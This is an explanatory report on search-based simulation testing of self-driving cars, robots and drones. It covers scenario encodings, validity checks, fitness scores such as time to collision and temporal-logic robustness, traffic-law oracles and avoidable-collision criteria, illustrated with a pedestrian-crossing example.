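# Search-based testing of self-driving cars, robots and drones

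## What search-based testing is and why autonomous systems need it

Search-based testing uses optimisation to find faults in software. An engineer describes the situations in which the software may have to work and writes a formula that scores how close a test run came to failure. An algorithm then searches for the situations that bring the software closest to failure. Engineers first used the method on ordinary programs and now also use it on self-driving cars, drones, ground robots and robot arms, mostly in simulation. For these systems, a failure may be a collision or a pedestrian the software never detected.

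In this report, the *system under test* is the driving, flying or robot software whose failures the engineer wants to find. A *scenario* is one complete test situation, made up of the road or terrain, the obstacles, the other actors, the weather and the mission.

### The closed loop

An autonomous system works in a cycle. Sensors record the surroundings, software estimates where the vehicle is and what is near it, a planner chooses a path, and a controller turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. By the next cycle, the car has moved, its camera points somewhere else, and the driver in the next lane may have braked in response.

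Tests of ordinary software usually check one input against one expected output, and engineers can test a driving network the same way. They feed it recorded camera images and compare each steering angle it returns with the angle the human driver chose. This is called open-loop, or offline, testing, because the network's output never affects the next image. In closed-loop, or online, testing, the network drives a car, nearly always a simulated one. Its steering therefore changes the next image, as Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) explain in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*.

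The difference matters because small errors add up. A car that points one degree away from its lane at 50 km/h drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres every second. After a little over six seconds it is 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane, the limit Ul Haq and colleagues set for a safety violation, even though no single image produced a large error. They tested steering networks from a public self-driving challenge in both modes. Every large error in the open-loop tests led to a severe violation in the closed loop, but the open-loop tests missed many of the violations that occurred when the networks drove. In their follow-up, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), they looked for situations in which open-loop testing is as accurate as closed-loop testing and found none.

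Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop results better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from both kinds of benchmark. The distance between the planned path and the recorded one was nearly useless for predicting closed-loop scores. Of seven driving systems, the one with the smallest error had the second-worst closed-loop score. A newer open-loop score, which counts collisions, departures from the road and progress, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop benchmark did (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order). Still, SafeDrive, which had the best collision score of the eight, fell from third in the open-loop ranking to fifth in the closed-loop one. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its caution, since the closed-loop benchmark penalises driving too slowly.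 Eight systems are a small sample, but the result suggests using open-loop scores to filter systems before closed-loop tests, not to replace those tests.

According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), an open-loop test, which uses recorded driving, only visits states that an expert driver reached, whereas a system that drives itself ends up in states that result from its own actions. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* that replayed data quickly stops being realistic once the car leaves the recorded path. They add that tests of a single component, such as the object detector, miss failures that arise between components. Finding those failures requires running the whole system through complete scenarios.

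### What one test consists of

*A Roadmap for Simulation-Based Testing of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2024) divides a test into four parts: the subject, its environment, a task, and an *oracle*, the rule for whether the run passed or failed. In a test of a function that adds two numbers, all four are trivial. The environment hardly matters, the task is one call, and the oracle compares the answer with the right sum. For a drone, the environment is the physical world, the task is a series of waypoints, and the oracle must cover a whole flight.

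A *simulator* replaces the physical world during testing. It supplies the map, models of vehicles and usually pedestrians, the physics of the moving vehicle, and artificial readings for cameras, radar, GPS and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). At each small time step, the system under test receives sensor readings and returns commands, and the simulator calculates the next state of the world. The simulator also records the exact position of everything at every step. Scoring depends on this information, which real test drives rarely provide. Researchers often use CARLA, an open-source simulator, and PreScan, a commercial one. No simulator copies the world perfectly, so testers still need to confirm simulated failures.

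Zhong and colleagues, following earlier work, describe scenarios at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car approaches a crossing pedestrian". A logical scenario gives each quantity a range, and a concrete scenario fixes every quantity at one value. The ranges in a logical scenario make up the *search space*, and each test is one concrete scenario from that space.

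### A pedestrian crosses the road

One example will serve for the rest of the report. A car drives down a straight road while a pedestrian waits at the side, three metres from the line along which the centre of the car travels. When the car comes within a certain distance, the pedestrian walks straight across. The search may change three numbers:

- the speed of the car, from 20 to 60 km/h;
- the distance between car and pedestrian at which the pedestrian starts to walk, from 5 to 60 metres;
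- the speed of the pedestrian, from 1 to 3 metres per second.

No value of any one of these is dangerous by itself. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and never brakes, and the pedestrian walks at 1.4 metres per second. If the pedestrian sets off when the car is 60 metres away, the car takes 4.3 seconds to arrive, and by then the pedestrian is three metres past its centre line. If the pedestrian sets off when the car is 10 metres away, the car passes after 0.7 seconds, with the pedestrian still two metres short of the centre line. At 30 metres the two meet almost exactly. Changing either speed changes the dangerous distance. A tester who varies one number at a time, with the others fixed at convenient values, can easily miss the dangerous combination.

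The example closely resembles a 2016 study by Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, which tested an industrial system that warns drivers of pedestrians in poor visibility. The search varied five numbers: the car's speed (3.5 to 90 km/h), the pedestrian's speed (3.5 to 18 km/h), the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting position, and the pedestrian's walking direction. Most of these tests would have been too dangerous to run with a real car and a real person or animal.

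### The search loop

The search needs a *fitness function*, a number computed from each run that says how close the system came to failing. For the pedestrian it could be the smallest distance between pedestrian and car during the run, with smaller meaning worse for the car. The loop then goes as follows:

1. Propose a few scenarios, often at random to begin with.
2. Run each one in the simulator with the system under test in control.
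3. Apply the oracle to each run, and store any scenario in which the system failed.
4. Compute the fitness of each run.
5. Keep the scenarios with the best fitness, meaning those that came closest to failure.
6. Vary them, by nudging some numbers or by combining two scenarios into one, and return to step 2 with the results.
7. Stop when the budget of time or simulations is gone.

A search on the earlier example of the car without brakes could hold both speeds fixed and vary only the starting distance. For simplicity, the score is the sideways gap between the pedestrian and the car's centre line as the car draws level. Two first guesses, 10 and 60 metres, give gaps of 2.0 and 3.0 metres. The search keeps 10 and tries variations of it. At 5 metres the gap grows to 2.5, so the search discards that distance. At 18 metres the gap shrinks to 1.2. The fifth run, at 26 metres, reduces it to 0.4,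 which is less than half the car's width, so the car hits the pedestrian.

The first four runs all passed, so the verdicts alone would have given the algorithm no direction to search in. This is why the fitness function and the oracle are separate, even when both use the same measurement. *Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026), an open testing platform for self-driving cars, separates the two. One component checks for collisions and other violations, and another returns guidance such as the minimum distance to other vehicles.

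A real system under test does brake, which is why testers run a simulator instead of solving an equation. Whether the car stops in time depends on when its software detects the pedestrian, what it predicts the pedestrian will do and how hard it brakes, and nobody can work these out in advance. The search works without this information because it treats the system as a black box, setting the scenario and reading the score.

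There is often time for only a limited number of simulations. In the work of Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, each simulation took an average of two minutes on a laptop, so a 150-minute search could run about 75. Even so, their method found scenarios in which the system failed to detect a pedestrian directly in front of the car or detected one only just before the collision. An expert at the company confirmed that its engineers had not come up with such scenarios when writing tests by hand.

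### Why not test everything, or test some other way

With three parameters, brute force is feasible. Ten values for each give 1,000 combinations, which take a little over eight hours at 30 seconds a run. But each new parameter multiplies the total by ten. If the tests also vary the light, the fog, the wetness of the road, a parked van and the speed of a second car, the count soon reaches ten parameters. Testing every combination would then take 10 billion runs, or about 9,500 years.

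Cheng and colleagues found that the number of scenarios their platform completes grows almost in proportion to the number of simulators running in parallel. Even at that rate, a thousand simulators would need nine and a half years to cover the ten-parameter grid. The grid is also coarse. Ten evenly spaced speeds between 3.5 and 90 km/h are almost 10 km/h apart, so the grid would miss a failure that occurs only between 44 and 48 km/h.

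Random sampling avoids the multiplication of scenarios because the tester decides how many to draw. However, it doesn't use the results of earlier runs, so it tests harmless regions as heavily as dangerous ones. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared it with a guided search that also used a learned model to skip unpromising simulations. Over 40 repetitions, the guided search had significantly better sets of critical scenarios from the thirtieth minute onwards. One advantage of random sampling is that the share of failures estimates how often the system will fail, provided the scenarios occur in the sample as often as they do in traffic. The share of failures in a guided search can't be used this way because the search favours dangerous scenarios.

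Formal verification tries to prove that a system meets a requirement in every situation a mathematical model allows. Search can only find counterexamples, so finding none does not prove that the system meets the requirement. But proofs are hard to scale to large systems. In 2021, Zhong and colleagues knew of no method that could verify a complete automated driving system, largely because the deep networks in its perception software are hard to verify.

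Road testing takes place in real conditions, but dangerous situations are rare on the road and testers can't produce them on demand. Zhong and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car is 20% safer than an average human driver. After any substantial change to the software, those miles may no longer show that the car is safe. A stored scenario can be run again on the changed software the same afternoon.

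### Where the method came from

Search-based testing is older than the self-driving car industry. Cohen, in *The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing*, traces it to 1976, when Webb Miller and David Spooner used numerical optimisation to generate test data for programs. The wider field, search-based software engineering, got its name in 2001.

Researchers were using search to test autonomous vehicles by 1993. In *Test and evaluation by genetic algorithms*, Schultz, Grefenstette and De Jong (1993) connected a vehicle's control software to a simulator and searched for combinations of faults with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the better old ones. They looked for the smallest set of faults that made the vehicle perform badly and the largest set it could tolerate without performing much worse.

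Carmakers adopted the method to test driver assistance. According to Cohen, DaimlerChrysler was one of the first industrial users, starting in the late 1990s, and the functions it tested included automated braking and parking. In this line of work, Bühler and Wegener's *Automatic Testing of an Autonomous Parking System Using Evolutionary Computation* (2004) searched for scenarios in which an automatic parking system manoeuvred badly. The search converged faster with a fitness function based on an area than with one based on a distance. In *Search-Based Testing with in-the-loop Systems*, Wegener and Kruse extended the method to test rigs that connect a car's real electronic control unit to a real-time simulation. Engineers usually wrote the tests for these rigs by hand.

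The field then widened because simulators became good enough to feed artificial camera images to a complete driving system, and because driving systems became available for anyone to download. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 32 studies that used such simulators, nearly all from 2018 to 2021. Drone testing developed in a similar way. *Automated Search-Based Robustness Testing for Autonomous Vehicle Software* searched for starting conditions and sequences of faults that would defeat the control software of a simulated unmanned aircraft, much as Schultz and colleagues had done. Besides the genetic algorithm, it used a second method with a surrogate model, a learned approximation of the simulator that takes less computation to run.

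By 2026 a newcomer could use the platform of Cheng and colleagues, which comes with twelve driving systems and five published search methods, instead of building all this from scratch. In one of its first demonstrations, a car stood still for a long time because its driving system, built on a vision-language model, had misidentified a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. In another, three cars running the same software blocked one another and none of them could move, a failure that no test with a single automated car would have produced.

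## Choosing what the search may change

A search algorithm works on lists of numbers, so an engineer has to write the scenario as such a list. For the pedestrian crossing the road, this is easy. The list (50, 30, 1.4) means that the car drives at 50 km/h and the pedestrian sets off when the car is 30 metres away, walking at 1.4 metres per second. A mutation changes one of the numbers, for example from 30 to 26. A crossover makes a new list from two old ones, for example by taking the car's speed from one and the pedestrian's numbers from the other. As long as each number stays within its range, the simulator can run the result.

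Describing a road or a room can take dozens of numbers, and many combinations of them give a road that no car could follow or a room that no robot could cross. The *encoding*, the way of turning a scenario into numbers, affects which failures the search can find and how much time it wastes on useless tests.

### Roads as pieces, points or bends

*Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation* (Gambi, Müller and Fraser, 2019) presents AsFault, a tool that searches for roads on which a car leaves its lane. It builds each road as a chain of straights, left turns and right turns. Müller's master's thesis describes the procedure. The generator places a straight piece at the edge of a square map, pointing inwards, and adds random pieces until the road leaves the map. A mutation replaces one piece with a new random one and shifts the pieces after it to fit.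 A crossover cuts two roads at random joints and swaps their tails. Roads may cross each other to form intersections, but no road may cross itself. In tests of two driving systems, AsFault caused up to twice as many lane departures as random testing.

Other tools store a few control points and compute a smooth curve from them. One example in *Two is Better Than One* (2023) uses a Catmull-Rom spline with nine control points. The curve runs through the middle seven, and the outer two only shape its ends. Each stretch of the curve depends on four points, so moving one point changes at most four stretches. *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing* (Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa, 2021) uses Bézier curves instead, where moving a control point changes the whole road. This makes it harder for a search to keep a dangerous bend while varying the rest.

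A third option is to list the road's curvature, or how sharply it bends, along its length. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the bend, so a bend with a radius of 20 metres has a curvature of 0.05, and a straight has zero. Its sign shows whether the road bends left or right. *Generation of Complex Road Networks Using a Simplified Logical Description* (2020) explains that a starting point, a starting direction and the curvature at every distance determine the road's course. Adding up the curvature gives the heading at each point, and moving in small steps along that heading gives the position.

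This is often called Frenet-space encoding, after a mathematical description of curves. The test generator Frenetic made it popular, and *Frenetic-lib* (Klikovits, Castellano and colleagues, 2023) turned Frenetic's encoding and genetic algorithm into a software library. *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* (Blattner, Birchler and colleagues, 2024) represents each road as 50 curvature values and the distance at which each applies. Its mutation sets a random position and its neighbours to the same random curvature, which puts a new bend in the road.

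### One road and one mutation

For example, suppose a road has six pieces, each 30 metres long, with curvature given in degrees per metre to keep the arithmetic simple. A curvature of 3 turns the road 90 degrees left, −3 turns it 90 degrees right, and 0 keeps it straight. Each turn has a radius of 19.1 metres, so it moves the road 19.1 metres forward and the same distance to the side. The road starts at the origin and heads east.

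The original list is (0, 0, 3, 3, −3, 0). The mutation changes the fifth number from −3 to 3. End points are in metres east and north of the start.

| Piece | Original value | Original heading and end point | Mutated value | Mutated heading and end point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | east, (30, 0) | 0 | east, (30, 0) |
| 2 | 0 | east, (60, 0) | 0 | east, (60, 0) |
| 3 | 3 | north, (79.1, 19.1) | 3 | north, (79.1, 19.1) |
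| 4 | 3 | west, (60, 38.2) | 3 | west, (60, 38.2) |
| 5 | −3 | north, (40.9, 57.3) | 3 | south, (40.9, 19.1) |
| 6 | 0 | north, (40.9, 87.3) | 0 | south, (40.9, −10.9) |

The original road runs east, doubles back through a hairpin and then leaves to the north. After the mutation, it turns south instead and crosses its own eastward stretch. To detect this, a program checks all ten pairs of non-neighbouring pieces. Piece 6 runs south, 40.9 metres east of the start, from 19.1 metres north of it to 10.9 metres south. Piece 2 runs from 30 to 60 metres due east of the start. They cross at (40.9, 0), so the program rejects the road.

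A road of 50 pieces needs 1,176 comparisons, which a computer can do in far less time than it takes to run a simulation. The check should cover the road's full width, since two stretches can overlap even when their centre lines never meet. Müller therefore compares the outlines of the pieces.

A weakness of the encoding in this example is that changing one number moves all of the road after that point, so a mutation near the start of the list can move almost the entire road.

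### Rooms and obstacle fields

The simplest way to encode a room is a grid with a 1 for each occupied cell and a 0 for each free one. A room of 50 by 50 metres with one-metre cells then needs 2,500 numbers. AmbieGen, the tool presented in *A search-based framework for automatic generation of testing environments for cyber–physical systems* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2022), describes a room of this size with 150 numbers. It divides the room into 50 strips, each one metre wide, and puts one wall in each. Three numbers give the wall's orientation, length (5 to 15 metres) and position along the strip. This encoding still allows about 10<sup>152</sup> different rooms.

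AmbieGen stores the scenario as a table with a column for each strip and a row for each property. Crossover exchanges columns between two tables, and mutation changes a cell or swaps columns. The same operations work for roads, where each column is a piece of road and the rows give its type, length and turn angle. An engineer can add a row to vary the slope or surface along the road. The five numbers in the pedestrian tests of Ben Abdessalem and colleagues could not represent such changes.

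AmbieGen scores a room without running the simulator, by having a route planner find a path from start to goal and measuring the path's length. A long path has many turns, which give the robot more chances to fail. The path was 79 metres long in one randomly generated room and 202 metres long in one room from the search. With two hours to generate rooms, AmbieGen found an average of nine failures of a simulated robot, compared with two for random search.

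### Other actors

Another car or a pedestrian needs a starting position and something to do. In the pedestrian example, the path is fixed and the search sets only the pedestrian's speed and the trigger that starts the movement. If the pedestrian set off at a fixed time, a car that slowed down early would arrive after the pedestrian had gone. A trigger based on distance avoids this because the pedestrian sets off when the car comes close enough, however the car drove until then.

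*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (Parashar and Fan, 2026) describes the other car by its lane, its distance ahead and to the side, its target speed and one of three driving styles. The car can follow traffic normally, brake suddenly, or accelerate and then brake, and further numbers set the timing and force of the braking. Because the driving style is a category, a mutation can only replace it with another style, not adjust it slightly.

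An encoding can also specify the driving step by step. In *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), the other car can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or carry on at each of the 40 steps of a test on a simulated two-lane highway. This allows about 9 × 10<sup>27</sup> sequences. *Dynasto* first trains the other car by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for causing collisions, so that it learns to react to the car under test. A genetic algorithm then replays its successful action sequences from different starting lanes, positions and speeds. The other car no longer reacts to anything during these replays, but the car under test still does. *Dynasto* found 60 to 70% more valid failures this way than with the trained car alone.

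### Keeping tests valid

A test can be invalid even when every value is within its allowed range. Objects must not overlap, the road must be drivable, the task must have a solution, and the other actors must behave as real ones might. Tools enforce these rules in several ways, each with drawbacks.

The simplest way to handle invalid tests is to reject them and generate new ones. Müller's first version checked each road only after finishing it, and generation took very long because random roads easily cross themselves. He then checked after adding each piece and backtracked if it caused a crossing. Roads still got stuck in corners, so he also banned any piece that led away from a target on the far side of the map. This sped up generation, but the randomly generated roads could no longer double back. Crossover and mutation can also fail, in which case the algorithm retries with a growing chance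 of giving up. If this produces too few new tests, it fills the gap with old ones.

Rejecting invalid roads wastes little time if a fast check catches them before the simulation. In a two-hour comparison by Humeniuk and colleagues, about 54 of Frenetic's 190 roads were invalid, against 12 of AmbieGen's 150. Yet the tools produced almost the same number of valid roads (136 and 138), and each averaged 14 failures. Blattner and colleagues put Frenetic's share of valid roads lower, at about half. They also note that the literature has no agreed definition of a turn that is too sharp, so the share depends partly on who sets the limit.

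Repair changes an invalid test until it is valid. *AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) describes an extension of Frenetic that adjusts the road's points to produce fewer invalid tests. Repair saves the work that went into a candidate, but the engineer must write a repair routine for each rule. Repair may also remove the bend that made the road's parent dangerous.

A penalty leaves the invalid test in the population but lowers its score. AmbieGen gives every test that breaks a rule a score of zero. This is easy to add, but a road that barely touches itself scores the same as one that crosses itself many times, so the scores don't guide the search back to valid roads. *Dynasto* uses a graded penalty, in which the other car gains 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for an invalid one in proportion to how far it intruded on the safe distance.

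That distance depends on both speeds. The formula assumes that both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, that the car under test reacts in 0.2 seconds and that 5 metres must remain between them. If the car under test drives at 30 metres per second and another car moves in front of it at 20, the gap must be at least 61 metres. A gap of 11 metres is enough if both drive at 30. *Dynasto* discards a crash if the other car cut in or braked inside this distance, or accelerated into the car under test from behind. Real drivers do cut in too closely, though, and testing with this rule won't show how the system handles them.

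Finally, an encoding can make some invalid tests impossible. Any list of curvatures produces a road without gaps or kinks, and capping the values at 0.1 rules out bends with a radius below ten metres. Crossings are harder to exclude because they depend on the whole list. An engineer could prevent them by keeping the heading within 90 degrees of the starting direction, so that the road always runs forward. But this would also exclude the valid hairpin in the table, and hairpins are good tests of a lane-keeping system.

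### Where the search starts

The first scenarios, or seeds, influence what the search finds later. Random seeds take no preparation and favour no particular kind of failure, but many are unlikely to cause one. For example, a car will rarely fail on a road with only straight pieces. AmbieGen therefore chooses the type of each road piece at random, with probabilities that depend on the previous piece, so that long runs of straights are unlikely.

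Hand-made seeds draw on what experts know. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests them in a fixed set of situations, such as a car braking ahead, and varies a few numbers, such as speeds. Parashar and Fan object that this particular test leaves out circumstances such as roadworks.

*Automated testing for self-driving cars using real-world roads* (Roseboom, 2022) used 30 roads picked by hand from Google Maps as seeds, each of which took at least five minutes to prepare. They led to more failures than random roads, averaging over two per two-hour run, compared with about one at best. However, building and checking these complicated roads took more than half of the two hours, compared with about an eighth for the random ones. The real roads were also three to six times as long and had about twice as many turns, so the experiment doesn't show whether realism or length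 caused the extra failures.

Seeds can also come from records of actual failures, much as drone testers rebuild real flights from their logs. In June 2026, Parashar and Fan started from 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety agency. They dropped reports without a readable description, then kept only those in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could easily reproduce these movements. They sorted the remaining 235 by type of road, the vehicles' movements and whether there were roadworks. Only 14 of the 25 possible combinations occurred, and in 104 of the crashes both vehicles were going straight at an intersection without roadworks.

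Researchers grouped 235 crashes into 20 clusters and had a language model write one scenario for each, because copying the records in proportion would have produced mostly the same test. Roadworks appeared in 9 of the crashes (4%) but in 3 of the clusters (15%). Of the 20 scenarios, 17 fully matched their cluster's road type, movements and roadworks. The simple rule-based driving software under test kept a safe distance from larger vehicles going straight, but it often hit the cones in roadworks.

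The language model wrote new crash descriptions based on the reports, rather than exact reconstructions, and invented a description where the reports contained nothing useful. It then adjusted speeds and positions to bring the vehicles closer together. The selection removed nine tenths of the crashes, including all those with a reversing vehicle. The study shows that crash records can supply varied and relevant tests, but Parashar and Fan did not compare their seeds with random ones, so it doesn't show whether seeds based on crash records find more failures than random seeds.

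### How wide to make the ranges

If a range is too narrow, the search misses failures, and the results don't show that it missed them. AmbieGen's road tests all took place on flat two-lane roads on a sunny day, so the search could not find a failure that requires rain or a steep hill, however many roads it tried. Engineers sometimes narrow a range just to avoid invalid tests. Roseboom limited the random roads to ten points because longer lists mostly gave invalid roads, but this limit also kept the valid roads simple.

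Ranges that are too wide do more harm in a guided search than in random sampling. Suppose the pedestrian could move at up to 15 metres per second, faster than any sprinter. Random sampling would waste some of its tests on impossible speeds, but a guided search would concentrate on them, because a pedestrian who covers the two metres to the side of the car in 0.13 seconds leaves no time to brake, and the test scores very well. Blattner and colleagues had this problem when the best-scoring roads in their search became jagged, so they added a step that smooths each new road.

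If the constraints on a search are too tight, it misses rare but critical situations, and if they are too loose, it returns unrealistic or invalid ones. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a search that lets the engineer adjust this trade-off. The search starts from recorded driving and lowers a scenario's score as the scenario moves away from the recorded conditions.

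The ranges also affect how thorough a campaign looks. *RoboVAST* (2026), which describes a system for testing robots, defines coverage as the share of valid scenarios in the search space that the tests include. One hundred tests cover 10% of a space with 1,000 valid scenarios. If the engineer narrows the ranges so that only 500 valid scenarios remain, the same number of tests covers 20%, although the robot has faced fewer kinds of situation.

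## Deciding what counts as a failure and measuring how close a test comes

Once a tester has set the ranges, every run needs a verdict from the oracle and a score from the fitness function.

A search that uses only pass/fail results is no better than random sampling until it finds its first failure. If 1 in 500 scenarios ends in a collision, finding one takes 500 runs on average, or almost 17 hours at two minutes a run.

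### Distance, time and position in the lane

The simplest score is the *minimum distance* between the car and another object during the run. *Time to collision* also takes speed into account. It is the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction, calculated by dividing the gap by the rate at which it shrinks. The lowest value during the run is the score.

These two scores can disagree, as in two runs of the pedestrian example with a car that brakes. In both, the pedestrian walks at 1 metre per second, and the car starts braking half a second after the pedestrian sets off. In the slow run, the car travels at 6 metres per second (22 km/h), the pedestrian sets off 13 metres ahead, and the car brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared. In the fast run, the car travels at 16 metres per second (58 km/h), the pedestrian sets off 26 metres ahead, and the car brakes hard,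 at 8 metres per second squared. The table gives the gap along the road, the car's speed and the time to collision.

| Moment | Slow run | Fast run |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian sets off | 13 m, 6 m/s, 2.2 s | 26 m, 16 m/s, 1.6 s |
| Car starts braking | 10 m, 6 m/s, 1.7 s | 18 m, 16 m/s, 1.1 s |
| Time to collision is lowest | 2 m, 2 m/s, 1.0 s | 4 m, 5.7 m/s, 0.7 s |
| Car stops | 1 m, 0 m/s | 2 m, 0 m/s |

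Both runs pass. The slow run came closer to failure by minimum distance (1 metre against 2), but the fast run came closer by time to collision (0.7 seconds against 1.0). A search guided by distance would therefore produce more gentle stops just short of the pedestrian, while one guided by time would produce more emergency braking at high speed. Minimum distance can also be small when there is no danger, as between cars in a traffic jam. Time to collision is undefined for two cars side by side at the same speed, even if they are only half a metre apart.

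A low score can also reveal danger in a test that the system passes. In *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, against an oncoming car that makes a U-turn. In three runs of one such scenario, Autoware hit the other car once and avoided it twice, with minimum times to collision of 0.29 and 0.32 seconds.

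Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Conflicts to Collisions* that searches guided by closeness scores concentrate on scenarios that are already near a crash and leave other hazards unexplored. Their method first searches for conflicts, which are hazardous situations that stop short of a collision, and then mutates them until they become collisions. In a single run on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, it found up to 12 distinct types of collision, twice as many as the best earlier methods, and used fewer simulations.

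For lane keeping, testers often measure the share of the car that is outside its lane. If a car 1.8 metres wide drives parallel to the lane marking with 45 centimetres of its width across it, the share is 25%. The oracle records a failure if the share exceeds a chosen limit. The share stays at zero until the car reaches the marking, so until then the search may need to use the car's distance from the centre of the lane as a guide.

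A car can stay in its lane and still drive dangerously. Birchler, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?*, give two examples of tests that pass a lane-keeping check. In one, the car ignores a speed bump at 50 km/h and heads towards solid roadside posts. In the other, it drives through a red light. To catch such failures, the oracle needs rules about what the car must do and when.

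### Turning a rule into a number

Engineers can write such rules in *temporal logic*, which combines statements about a single moment with words about time. "Always" means the statement holds at every moment of the run, and "eventually" means it holds at some moment. Either can have a time limit, as in "eventually within two seconds".

A run either satisfies a rule or breaks it, which again gives only a verdict. *Robustness* turns the rule into a signed margin, positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. The calculation builds up from simple statements:

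- "The speed is below 80" scores 80 minus the speed, so a speed of 75 scores 5 and a speed of 85 scores −5.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two scores, because breaking either part breaks the whole.
- "A or B" takes the larger, because satisfying either part is enough.
- "Always" takes the minimum over time, and "eventually" takes the maximum.
- "If A, then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so it takes the larger of those two scores.

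The table below scores a run against the rule "always, if the pedestrian is less than 20 metres ahead, the car's speed must eventually fall below 10 km/h within two seconds". The car slows by 7 km/h every second and has stopped by the fifth second. The fourth column is the score for "the pedestrian is not less than 20 metres ahead", which is the gap minus 20. The fifth is the highest score for "the speed is below 10" over the next two seconds. The last column is the larger of these two scores.

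| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Speed (km/h) | Not within 20 m | Below 10 km/h within 2 s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 32 | 10 | −8 | 10 |
| 1 | 22 | 25 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 12 | 11 | −8 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the last column, so the robustness of the run is 2. Now suppose the car starts slowing one second later. After two seconds it is 13 metres from the pedestrian at 25 km/h, and two seconds after that it is still travelling at 11 km/h. The score at that moment is −1, and so is the robustness of the run. The car still stops 80 centimetres short of the pedestrian, so an oracle that checks only for collisions would pass the run even though it breaks the rule.

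The example also shows a weakness of robustness. The 2 is a margin in metres and the −1 is in km/h, so the calculation compares quantities with different units. Dividing each margin by the range of its quantity makes them more comparable, but the choice of scale still influences where the search goes. Another weakness is that a single moment determines the score, so a change that makes the rest of the run more dangerous doesn't affect it.

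Falsification tools for control software search for negative robustness in the same way.

### Traffic laws as oracles

*LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) translates Chinese traffic laws into temporal logic and searches for situations in which Apollo would break them. Its language describes the road from the driver's point of view, with terms such as the car's speed, the colour of the light ahead and whether a pedestrian with right of way is in front, so the same formula works on any map.

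Engineers doing this translation have to decide what a law means. Under Chinese law, a vehicle that has crossed the stop line when the light is yellow may continue. Sun and colleagues turned this into two requirements. A car already at the line must be moving faster than 0.5 km/h within two time steps, and a car that still has a safe distance to the line must slow to below 0.5 km/h within three. The law contains none of these numbers, so a car flagged by this oracle may have violated only the engineers' interpretation of the law.

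Drivers can break such a law by hesitating at the line or by rushing towards it, and a search with a single score might find only one of these. *LawBreaker* therefore splits each law into the ways of breaking it. For example, "always, if A or B, then C" gives the search two targets, "eventually A without C" and "eventually B without C". A genetic algorithm scores every run against every target not yet reached and keeps the closest run for each. The score measures the violation, so its sign is the reverse of the one above. With a speed limit of 80 km/h, a top speed of 85 scores 5 instead of −5.

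Of the 60 rules that Sun and colleagues examined, their language could express 57, and they could test 24 in the simulator. One that it couldn't express requires drivers to obey ferry staff. They couldn't test many others, including all 12 motorway rules, because they lacked a suitable map. Apollo broke 14 of the 24 testable rules, and 173 of the generated tests caused accidents. In one test, it reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In another, it rushed through a yellow light and crashed, although it had room to stop. The experiments gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects because its perception software was still under development, so mistakes in detecting those objects can't explain the violations.

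Since then, breaches of traffic rules have also led to recalls of robotaxis.

### Crashes that nobody could avoid

A search that rewards closeness to a crash will favour unavoidable crashes, like the one with the impossibly fast pedestrian. Reporting these as faults wastes developers' time. According to the review *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), one search treated every collision as critical, and in some of its results the pedestrian was to blame. Another search avoided the question of blame by allowing only scenarios in which the car under test runs into the vehicle ahead.

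Zhong and colleagues distinguish blame from avoidability. They call a scenario "responsible" if the car under test is at least partly at fault, and "avoidable" if a proper reaction would have prevented the danger. One of the tools they reviewed ignores collisions in which the car was standing still, which removes some cases where it was clearly not responsible. But if another driver runs a red light and the car doesn't brake despite having time to, it has still driven badly, even if the law blames the other driver. Zhong and colleagues argue that automated cars should avoid such accidents too. *Collision avoidance testing of the Waymo automated driving system*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes how the robotaxi company tests for this, using scenarios in which other road users start the conflict and the car must take urgent evasive action.

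In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Calò, Arcaini and colleagues (2020) defined a collision as avoidable if the same driving system, with different settings in its path planner, would have avoided it in the same scenario. This definition needs no expert judgement. The settings are weights that determine how strongly the planner penalises things like harsh acceleration or a dangerous path. One of the paper's two searches looked for a collision and then for settings that prevented it. The second looked for both at once and found more avoidable collisions, including in some cases where the first search found none. The first search tended to settle on crashes so severe that no settings could prevent them.

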